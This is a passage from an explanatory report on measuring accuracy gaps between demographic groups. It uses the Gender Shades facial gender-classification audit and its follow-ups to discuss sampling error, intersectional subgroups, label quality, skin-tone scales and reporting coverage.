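A different threshold could have narrowed that gap for Microsoft and IBM, but probably would not have closed it. Both systems made more errors on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people of the same gender. A threshold that helped darker-skinned women would have produced more errors for darker-skinned men, whose error rates were already 6% with Microsoft and 12% with IBM. With Face++, the whole difference was among women, so a lower threshold for classifying a face as female might have helped more. Nobody outside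 Megvii, which makes Face++, could check this because the system did not return confidence scores.

### Whether the photographs explain the gap

Some of the lower-quality photographs came from the countries that supplied most of the darker-skinned faces. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal had the most uneven lighting. About 97% of the European members of parliament had lighter skin, and 86% of the African members had darker skin. A system that made more errors only because of poor photographs would therefore have appeared to make them because of dark skin.

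Buolamwini and Gebru answered this objection with the 437 South African members, 346 of them darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned. These portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and had the most consistent pose and lighting of any country's. The error rates were:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
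| **Face++** | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **IBM** | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern is the same as in the full set, so differences between the countries' photographs cannot be the main explanation. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so their error rates of zero are imprecise. Still, chance is a poor explanation for such a large difference. If Microsoft's system had been as likely to misclassify a lighter-skinned woman as a darker-skinned one, it would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of getting all 27 right.

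The South African comparison does not rule out differences in photo quality as a cause of the errors. Default camera settings often expose light skin better than dark skin, so two people photographed in the same room by the same photographer may not get equally good pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru also accepted that the direct cause might be face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man, that are associated with dark skin and were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) summarises a later experiment by Muthukumar, which found that skin type itself had a minimal effect.

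A year later, newer versions of the software classified nearly all of the photographs correctly, which is the strongest evidence that they were good enough.

### The re-test of August 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, without naming the companies in the paper. Results naming the companies became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days, and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test on August 21, 2018, and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition firm.

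The gaps in this table are across all four groups.

| System | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error rate for darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 1.5% |
| **Face++** | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 17.0% |
| **Kairos** | not tested | 22.5 points | 22.5% |
| **Amazon** | not tested | 31.4 points | 31.4% |

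The three original gaps shrank because the software improved most for the group it had misclassified most often. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already close to zero, fell by at most 0.3 points. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gaps without giving up overall accuracy.

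Amazon's system had an overall error rate of 8.7%, lower than IBM's or Megvii's in 2017, but it misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini argued that publicly naming the companies had pushed them to act, because the two companies left out of the first audit still had gaps as large as the other three had shown a year earlier. The speed of the new releases fits that account. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and five companies are a small sample. IBM had also told Buolamwini that it had been steadily improving its software, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*.

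A second doubt is whether the improvements carried over to other photos. The re-test used the same 1,270 people as the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini point out that nobody had given the companies the dataset, but the original paper explained how to assemble it from public websites. A company could therefore have tuned its software to these portraits, or to official portraits in general, without improving it as much on ordinary snapshots. Checking this would have required a second balanced set of faces that the companies had never seen, which Raji and Buolamwini recommended building.

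### How the companies responded

When IBM and Microsoft announced their new versions, both referred to Gender Shades and emphasised better training data. IBM also repeated the audit itself and published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers to which the software assigned more than 99% confidence. In 2019 it released a collection of a million face images for studying diversity (Insurance Journal, *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, 2019). IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

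Amazon disputed the results. Matt Wood, who was in charge of AI at its cloud computing division, AWS, set out the objections in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image-analysis service, which it was then selling to customers including police forces.

Wood wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. That version was outdated when the results appeared in January 2019, but customers were using it in August 2018, so the objection does not count against the results for that month.

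Amazon had also run its own test on 12,000 images, ten times as many as in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification between the groups. But the post gave no error rates, and the groups were ethnic categories such as "African American", which include people with a wide range of skin types. A weakness that mainly affected the darkest-skinned women could be much less visible in such a test.

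Wood's other main complaint was that the study tested the wrong feature. Gender classification is a form of facial analysis, which predicts the attributes of a face. Police use facial recognition, which looks for a match between faces, and Amazon recommended that they accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. In its own trial, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at that setting. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, likewise criticised journalists for confusing the two technologies.

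The distinction is sound, because an error rate for guessing gender does not estimate the risk of a wrongful arrest. According to Inquirer Technology's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, Buolamwini replied that if one of a company's face products has been shown to be biased, the company should check all the others. Later that year, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported that NIST's test of 189 face-matching algorithms had found demographic differences in most of them. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

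### Withdrawn products and newer benchmarks

Two of the products tested in 2017 and 2018 no longer exist in the form that the researchers tested. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its system for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to the police until the United States had a federal law on the subject. IBM also stopped making facial analysis software, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Microsoft, which had already reduced the gap in its product to 1.5 points, announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with features that guessed age and emotional state. *My Kind of Woman*, a 2024 paper, tested Amazon's service while it still offered gender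 classification.

The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of the portraits. Instead, it released the systems' original outputs from the 2018 paper. Researchers can use these to recheck the published calculations, but they cannot run a new system on the same faces.

Later benchmarks cover more tasks. *FACET* (2023), which compares how well computer vision systems recognise people in different groups, uses recall for each class as its main measure. One reason is that a false positive may not belong to any group, since a person reported where there is none has no skin tone or gender. The other is that opposite biases for two classes can cancel out, as they did in the age-band example.

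In November 2025, *Nature* published Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented to this use of their pictures. The participants described themselves, including their pronouns and ancestry, whereas the annotators of Gender Shades had to judge by names and appearance. Evaluators can use FHIBE to test whether software finds a face in a picture or recognises that two pictures show the same person. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and they linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group.

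## Planning a test by group and estimating accuracy gaps

Before measuring error rates in the Gender Shades audit, Buolamwini and Gebru had to decide which groups to compare, whose photographs to use and what to count as an error. Every disaggregated evaluation involves such choices, and they affect the size of the measured gap. Chance also affects it, because a test covers only a sample of the people a system will be used on.

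### Choosing the people, the groups and the metric

In 2021, Barocas and colleagues set out the main choices and distinguished two purposes. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, while a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to rule out other explanations for its results. They judged that most well-known evaluations were exploratory, because other explanations are hard to rule out. For example, NIST found that face recognition software more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. But NIST noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups, which might explain the result.

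An evaluator can remove such a difference by holding the other factor constant, but this can hide a real gap. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will not show this gap. Testing every group under a range of conditions gives the most conclusive results but requires the most data.

The source of the data matters for the same reason. Reusing an existing dataset is cheap, but accuracy on clear, front-facing portraits is weak evidence of how well software will count a shop's customers through a camera on the wall. Records from the system's own use match the conditions it works in, but they may include few members of some groups and may not list each person's group. Some evaluators infer group membership when it is missing. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that this distorts the estimates for each group unless the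 inferred probabilities are accurate, and gives a way to calculate how large the distortion could plausibly be. Recruiting new participants avoids the need to infer, because the evaluator can ask them which groups they belong to, but it is the most expensive option.

The evaluator must also decide how many people to test from each group. Suppose the evaluator can test 1,000 people, a tenth of the population belongs to a minority, and the classifier is right about 90% of the time for both groups. If the sample mirrors the population, with 900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is 6.2 percentage points. With 500 people from each group, it is 3.7 points. The balanced sample is better for comparing groups, and the evaluator can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting the two results nine to one.

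Outsiders' findings may be more credible than a developer's own, but outsiders can usually only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A developer can test a system before release and examine each part separately. Both need to test the full sequence of steps, including any early ones such as the face detection that comes before face identification. A laboratory test leaves out the human operator, who may accept or overrule the software's suggestions.

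Accuracy counts all errors the same, so a test of face recognition at an office door should also report how often the system locks out employees and how often it lets in strangers. Error rates are often clearer than accuracies because, as NIST has warned, readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%.

### Margins of error

The usual way to express the effect of chance is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n people, a common approximation is:

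p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Microsoft's classifier misclassified 20.8% of the 271 darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades benchmark. The formula gives a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 16% to about 26%. Halving the margin would require testing about four times as many women.

The formula fails when a group has no errors, because the margin is then zero. None of the three systems misclassified any of the roughly 27 lighter-skinned women from South Africa. But a system with a true error rate of 10% would still classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time (0.9^27 = 0.058), so the test cannot rule out an error rate of about 10%. A quick rule for groups with no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n, which here is 11%.

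The gap between two groups' accuracies is less certain than either accuracy, because both are estimates. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of 500 people in one group and 85% of 500 in another. The gap is 5 points with a margin of 4.1, so its interval excludes zero, even though the intervals for the two accuracies (87.4% to 92.6% and 81.9% to 88.1%) overlap slightly. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is therefore too strict a test of whether the gap could be due to chance.

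The opposite mistake is to treat a test's failure to detect a gap as evidence of parity. If a classifier scores 90% on 100 people from each of two groups, the measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is 8.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 92% accuracy, a tester needs about 3,200 people per group.

These calculations assume that every case is independent, which is false if one person supplies many cases. Christine Herlihy and colleagues used 4,282 recorded speech snippets from only 105 speakers in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. If a fifth of the variation in errors is between speakers, those snippets provide only about as much information as 480 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this will be about a third of the correct width. For such data, Barocas and colleagues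 recommend mixed-effects regression, which estimates the variation between speakers separately.

An interval accounts only for random sampling error. Members of parliament, for example, are not a random sample of the public, and including more of them would not change that.

### Why the largest gap is usually overstated

With more than two groups, evaluators often report the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. This estimate tends to be too high because sampling error is likely to have raised the highest measured accuracy and lowered the lowest, and both errors widen the gap.

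The table shows the size of the effect for a classifier that is right 90% of the time for every group, so the true gap is zero. Each test includes 1,000 people.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 16 points |

A company that tested ten groups might therefore report a 9-point accuracy gap in a classifier that is equally accurate for all of them. It might then retrain the classifier to help the worst group, test it on new people and find that the group's accuracy had risen from about 85% to 90%. The same rise would have appeared without retraining. The bias is much smaller if one group's true accuracy is far below the rest, because chance then has little effect on which group scores lowest.

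Lum, Zhang and Bower showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that the problem affects other summaries too. They tested six, including the ratio of the highest to the lowest figure and the average distance from the mean. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overestimated the true differences, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A spam filter could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true variation were the same.

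Their correction uses the variance, the average squared distance of the groups' accuracies from their mean (with a small adjustment for the number of groups). On average:

measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

The tester can estimate the last term, the sampling variance, and subtract it from the measured variance. With ten groups of 100 people and accuracies near 90%, chance alone gives a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 points, so the sampling variance is 9. If the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured variance is 25. The corrected variance is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies is 4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero. Statisticians have used this formula since the 1950s, and researchers in medicine and psychology commonly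 use it to combine the results of separate studies.

The bootstrap, a standard way to put a confidence interval around the corrected figure, repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected and recalculates the estimate each time. Each redraw adds a second layer of sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the sampling variance. They tested this "double-corrected" version on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% intervals contained zero in 99.7% of 1,000 runs with the double correction, but never with the single correction.

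The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but after the double correction, both intervals included zero.

Lum and colleagues' method estimates how much accuracy varies between groups, but it does not correct the measured largest gap or identify the worst-served group. A tester can check the largest gap with a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the group labels thousands of times and records the largest gap after each shuffle. In the example with ten groups of 100, about 5% of shuffles would give a gap of more than 13 points, so a measured gap of 9 points would be consistent with chance, while a gap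 of 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

### Intersectional groups

Small groups would be less of a problem if evaluators could test one attribute at a time, but accuracy can be equal for each attribute and very unequal for combinations of them. In this invented example, each of the four combinations has the same number of people:

| | Under 50 | 50 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
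| **Women** | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| **Men** | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| **Everyone** | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The classifier is wrong five times as often for older women as for younger women, yet separate tests by sex and by age find no gap. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a chosen result. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, Kearns's group studied rates of favourable decisions and false positive rates, but the arithmetic is the same for accuracy.

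Kearns and colleagues proposed requiring parity for every subgroup that the demographic attributes can define. The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 subgroups if every attribute must be specified, and 59,049 if some can be left out. Most of these subgroups contain too few people to measure, so they multiply each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. A 20-point shortfall for 1% of people then counts the same as a 0.4-point shortfall for half of them. This weighting prevents false alarms from tiny groups, but it also allows severe failures for a small minority.

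Splitting a large dataset by even a few attributes can leave very few people in some groups. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It contained 2,689 female patients, of whom 620 were aged 80 or over, and only six of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by two sexes, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories produced 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators commonly drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide the people an intersectional test should protect.

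Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a system is equally accurate for all 32 groups and a tester checks each one at the usual 5% significance level, the tester should expect 1.6 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is about 80% if the checks are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. For 32 checks, it makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide, so real gaps become harder to detect. Another remedy is to run an exploratory search of one dataset for groups with apparent gaps, then a confirmatory test of only those groups on new data.

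Language model rankings involve a similar compromise. *Who Defines "Best"?* sorted 135,634 judgments of chatbot answers by the topic of the user's request. Using more topics made each one more specific but left fewer judgments in each, so it was harder to tell any two models apart. The researchers settled on 400 topics and built a tool that lets users choose and weight the ones that matter to them. A similar tool for demographic groups would let a hospital give most weight to the kinds of patients it treats, but it would also let a seller look for weights that make a product seem fair.

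### Estimating accuracy for small groups

A tester who cannot recruit more people can borrow information from other groups. The basic technique is shrinkage, which moves each group's measured accuracy towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

estimate = average + w × (measured accuracy − average)

The weight w is the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose average accuracy is 90%, the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the classifier is right for 19 of the 25 people in one group, or 76%. The sampling standard deviation for a group of 25 is about 6 points, so w = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the estimate is 87.2%. For a group of 2,500 people with the same 76% accuracy, w is 0.96 and the estimate is 76.5%.

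Herlihy and colleagues' method, structured regression, also uses similarities between groups. It fits a model that predicts the measured accuracy for each of the 32 groups from sex, age band, race and facts about the patients' health, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. The estimate for Hispanic women aged 80 or over therefore draws on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people of that age. Larger groups have more influence on the fit. The model also has a separate adjustment for each group, so it can reproduce any pattern in the data, but a penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data clearly support them. The researchers set the strength of the penalty by checking how well the model predicted held-out data.

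To test structured regression, researchers used a system that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true figure for every group, then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true figures. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were all much more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on these small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

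Shrinkage biases each group's estimate towards the average. If the classifier's true accuracy for the group of 25 is 76%, shrinkage will make a serious failure look like a mild one. The methods reduce the typical error across all groups, but may not reduce it for a group that is unlike the others. A careful report would give the raw count, 19 correct out of 25, next to the adjusted estimate.

The regression can also help explain a gap. Suppose a system is 5 points less accurate for women than for men and 4 points less accurate for Black people than for white people. If the two effects add up, it should be 9 points less accurate for Black women than for white men. A much larger gap suggests a problem specific to Black women, perhaps a shortage of them in the training data. Herlihy and colleagues found that health differences accounted for some of the variation in accuracy among the diabetes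 patients, but adding race, age and sex still improved the fit. They found no differences between groups in the rate of missed readmissions, but they attributed this to small samples and warned against taking it as proof of equality.

Another approach is to generate synthetic records. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) added them to small intersectional groups in the Adult data, and its estimates were closer to the true figures than those from the real test set alone. But a generator is trained on real records, so it has the least data on the smallest groups.

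### Publishing the results

Developers often publish test results in a model card, a document released with a model that describes its intended uses, performance and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and wanted it to include results for different groups, but many developers leave group results out.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers had published at the release of 186 general-purpose AI models, up to the third quarter of 2025. For 121 models (65%), this material included no evaluation of performance differences between groups, whether demographic groups or speakers of different languages and accents. The researchers graded the rest from 1, for a vague mention, to 3, for a full account of the method. The average grade was about 2, meaning concrete results with little explanation of how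 the developer obtained them. The grades measured only detail, so a thorough description of a badly designed test could still score 3.

Outside researchers scored 2.64 across the survey's seven topics, while developers scored 0.77. The comparison favors outside researchers because a developer who did not mention a topic scored zero for it, while outside studies counted only for the topics they addressed. Interviews with developers suggested why so many had published nothing. One developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

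European Union regulation will soon require some of this information for high-risk systems. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 of the AI Act requires training and testing data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific people or groups. Neither article requires accuracy parity, and the Act sets no maximum gap. Grazioso and colleagues write that it leaves the choice of metric to providers, technical standards and the interpretation of discrimination law.

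Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which a provider may need to record who belongs to which group.

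## How labels and group categories affect the result

To compute accuracy by group, an evaluator needs a true label and a group for every person. Either can be recorded incorrectly, and testing more people doesn't make such mistakes less common.

### When the recorded label is wrong

Accuracy measures how often a classifier agrees with the recorded label, which may be wrong. In an invented example, a hospital tests two programs that predict whether patients have a disease. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The doctors who supplied the labels diagnosed all 200 ill patients in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B, and recorded the other 100 as healthy. One program matches the doctors' diagnoses exactly, while the other always predicts correctly who is ill.

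| Program | Agrees with labels, group A | Agrees with labels, group B | Truly right, group A | Truly right, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies the doctors** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Detects the disease** | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The copying program satisfies accuracy parity perfectly, although it misses half of the ill patients in group B. The flawless program appears to have a 10-point accuracy gap, so a hospital that relied on accuracy parity would buy the copying program. Recall and precision would not reveal the missed patients, because the copying program scores 100% on every measure that uses the doctors' labels.

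Label errors can also create a gap where there is none. Suppose a two-class classifier is truly right for 90% of people in both groups, but the labels are wrong for 2% of group A and 10% of group B. A prediction matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, measured accuracy is:

- Group A: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4%
- Group B: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%

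Measured accuracy differs by 6.4 points between groups that the classifier serves equally well. However, if the same people labelled the training and test data, the classifier may make the same errors they did, and measured accuracy can then be too high for the group with the worst labels.

An evaluator can estimate how much label errors affect the comparison by checking a sample of labels from each group with a more reliable method, such as a better medical test. For some labels, no such method exists because people disagree about the correct answer.

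### What counts as the correct gender

The labels in Gender Shades recorded how annotators perceived each member of parliament. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the companies' documentation did not say whether the software classified gender identity or biological sex. The two can differ for transgender people.

Researchers in the field had mostly ignored this difference. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition from 1995 to 2017. Of these, 55 treated gender as binary and 42 treated it as fixed. One team suspected that a photograph labelled female showed "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender.

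In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured gender classification errors in services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They tested the services on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. They counted "female" as correct for trans women and "male" as correct for trans men.

| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly |
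|---|---|
| **#woman** | 98.3% |
| **#man** | 97.6% |
| **#transwoman** | 87.3% |
| **#transman** | 70.5% |
| **#nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender** | 0% |

The figure is zero because the services could answer only "male" or "female". The other figures are less certain because people who use these hashtags may not be typical, and some of those who chose #man or #woman may also be transgender. If some are, the true gap between transgender people and others is probably larger than the table shows.

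With different labels, the same predictions could have produced a much better result. If the researchers had used annotators' perceptions as labels, as in Gender Shades, and the annotators had judged trans men as the software did, accuracy for trans men would have been 100%, for the same reason that the program copying the doctors scored 100%. The result also depends on which people are included. Average accuracy is 88% for the four hashtags that fit the services' two categories, but 51% for all seven.

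The right label depends on what the software is for. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023) distinguishes between testing how a model treats people's own identities, which requires self-reported labels, and testing how it performs on people perceived in a certain way. Software that greets a customer as "Mr" or "Ms" should be right about how the customer identifies. A study of how viewers judge faces needs labels for perceived gender, but its accuracy figure measures how often the model agrees with viewers.

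Some papers Keyes examined proposed using gender recognition to control access to bathrooms and alert staff if someone of the "wrong" gender entered. A misclassified trans person could then face a confrontation or the police. Keyes rejected the defence that every algorithm makes some errors, because these errors fall disproportionately on people other institutions already misclassify.

Better training data might help the software recognise trans men, but it cannot raise the 0% for non-binary people as long as the software can give only two answers. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, later reviewed 50 papers on facial and gender recognition and found that only seven considered trans and non-binary people. One alternative is to ask people, as Sony did by letting participants in its 2025 benchmark state their own pronouns.

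### Sorting people by skin tone

The choice of groups also depends on judgment. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped photographs by skin type rather than race, but they accepted race as a suitable category for other data, such as records used to predict reoffending.

Skin type also has weaknesses as a category. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Gender Shades used, classifies how skin reacts to sunlight, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. According to *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research*, the scale's creator originally designed it only for non-Hispanic white people and added types V and VI later. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people, especially those with darker skin, find it less inclusive than other scales, and that it misses differences in hue.

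Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared the Fitzpatrick scale with readings from a colorimeter, a device that measures colour directly on the skin. By their main measure, the Fitzpatrick types overlapped in colour more than the categories of two other scales. They also asked online annotators to assign Fitzpatrick types from close-up images of skin. The annotators' labels matched those of dermatologists 55.8% of the time overall, but only 36.1% for type IV.

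Labelling errors for type IV matter most in Gender Shades, which groups types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". Labelling a type IV person as type III puts them in the wrong group, while confusing types V and VI doesn't affect the grouping. The 36.1% figure overstates the audit's exposure to this problem, because a dermatologist decided the final labels from portraits and the chosen countries lay at opposite ends of the skin type scale.

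Random labelling mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system misclassifies 20% of darker-skinned people and 2% of lighter-skinned people, and the two groups are the same size. If annotators put a random 10% of each group into the other, the measured error rates are 18.2% and 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. Mistakes that depend on the photograph can have the opposite effect. If people in dim pictures look darker to annotators, and dim pictures are also harder for the software to classify, the "darker" group will contain too many difficult pictures and the gap will look too large.

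Merging six skin types into two means fewer labelling mistakes affect the result, but it hides differences within each group. MIT News reported that two of the systems in Gender Shades did much worse on women with type VI skin than on darker-skinned women as a whole.

### How well raters and instruments agree

The main alternative for photographs is the Monk scale, which Google released in 2022. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed its ten tones to represent skin colour as people perceive it. Schumann, Monk and colleagues tested it on pictures of 19 people, with 25 ratings per picture from annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's own for 18 of the 19.

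Ratings still varied by region. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one subject between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose tones 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

Individual raters agree much less often on the exact tone. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated the same 1,000 people on the Monk scale. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Random choices would have given 10% and 28%. The scale therefore separates light from dark skin well, but a table of accuracy for each of the ten tones would count many people under a neighbouring tone. Broader bands are more reliable, and an evaluator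 can move each boundary between bands by one tone to check whether the accuracy gap remains.

Agreement among annotators does not prove that their labels are right, because they may share a bias. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that annotators agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin without a visible face. They suggested that a face provides useful context but may also lead annotators to judge skin tone by race. They also reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin tone labels. Only nine described the labelling process, analysed the annotators' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms as skin tone categories, such as "Asian-skin".

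Instruments avoid some of these problems. In the study by Weir and colleagues, repeated colorimeter readings agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. But a colorimeter requires the person to be present. Colour values extracted from close-up images agreed very poorly with the readings, scoring between 0 and 0.19.

Two instruments can also give different readings for the same skin. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave consistent readings, but the two devices differed by an average of 36 degrees on a standard index that combines lightness and yellowness. In the most extreme case, a participant who reported type I skin got a reading corresponding to type VI. Self-reports were much closer to the experimenters' judgments, with a correlation of 0.95, although both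 could be wrong in the same direction.

The choice of skin-tone scale can affect whether a test finds a disparity. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on images of harmless skin lesions and compared its risk scores across skin tones. The scores differed more between tones far apart on the Monk scale than between types far apart on the Fitzpatrick scale, so the researchers suggested that the Monk scale may be better at revealing disparities. Part of the effect could be chance, because dividing the same 587 lesions into ten groups instead of six leaves fewer in each.

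### Cases left out of the count

Accuracy also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers above 99% confidence. In Raji and Buolamwini's re-test, which counted whichever label the software scored higher, the rate was 16.97%, about five times as high.

This invented example shows how such a rule can hide a large gap. Each group contains 100 people.

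| Group | Answers above 99% confidence | Wrong answers among these | Reported error rate | People with a correct, confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Darker-skinned women** | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 58 |
| **Lighter-skinned men** | 98 | 0 | 0% | 98 |

The reported error rates differ by 3.3 points, but the share of people who get a correct, confident answer differs by 40 points. IBM's confidence scores tended to be lowest for darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would probably exclude more of them than of any other group. IBM's figure is useful to a customer who discards every answer below 99% confidence and has another way to handle those people, but it does not describe the service for a customer who accepts every answer.

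The outside re-test by Raji and Buolamwini also excluded some photographs, because it left out those in which the software found no face. This probably made little difference with official portraits, which are clear, but it could matter with ordinary snapshots. If software fails to find 5 of 100 faces and misclassifies 2 of the remaining 95, its error rate is 2.1% when the missed faces are left out and 7% when they are counted as errors. Missed faces are the main problem for people whose faces the software cannot detect, as once happened to Buolamwini.

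Researchers exclude some people or pictures before testing the software. Buolamwini and Gebru could not label 90 of the 2,284 people in the older Adience collection because the photographs were not clear enough. Scheuerman and colleagues removed pictures that were blurred or heavily filtered, or that hid more than a quarter of the face, to test the services under ideal conditions. Their results may therefore understate the errors on everyday photographs.

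Evaluators should report coverage, the share of each group for whom the system gave an answer that counted, alongside accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that got a correct answer. If they report only accuracy, a developer could achieve parity by discarding more of the uncertain answers for the worst-served group until the rest were as accurate as everyone else's. For example, if accuracy is 95% for both groups but coverage is 60% for one and 98% for the other, the system answers correctly for 57% of the first group and 93% of the second.

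## Equal accuracy compared with equal error rates and equal predictive values

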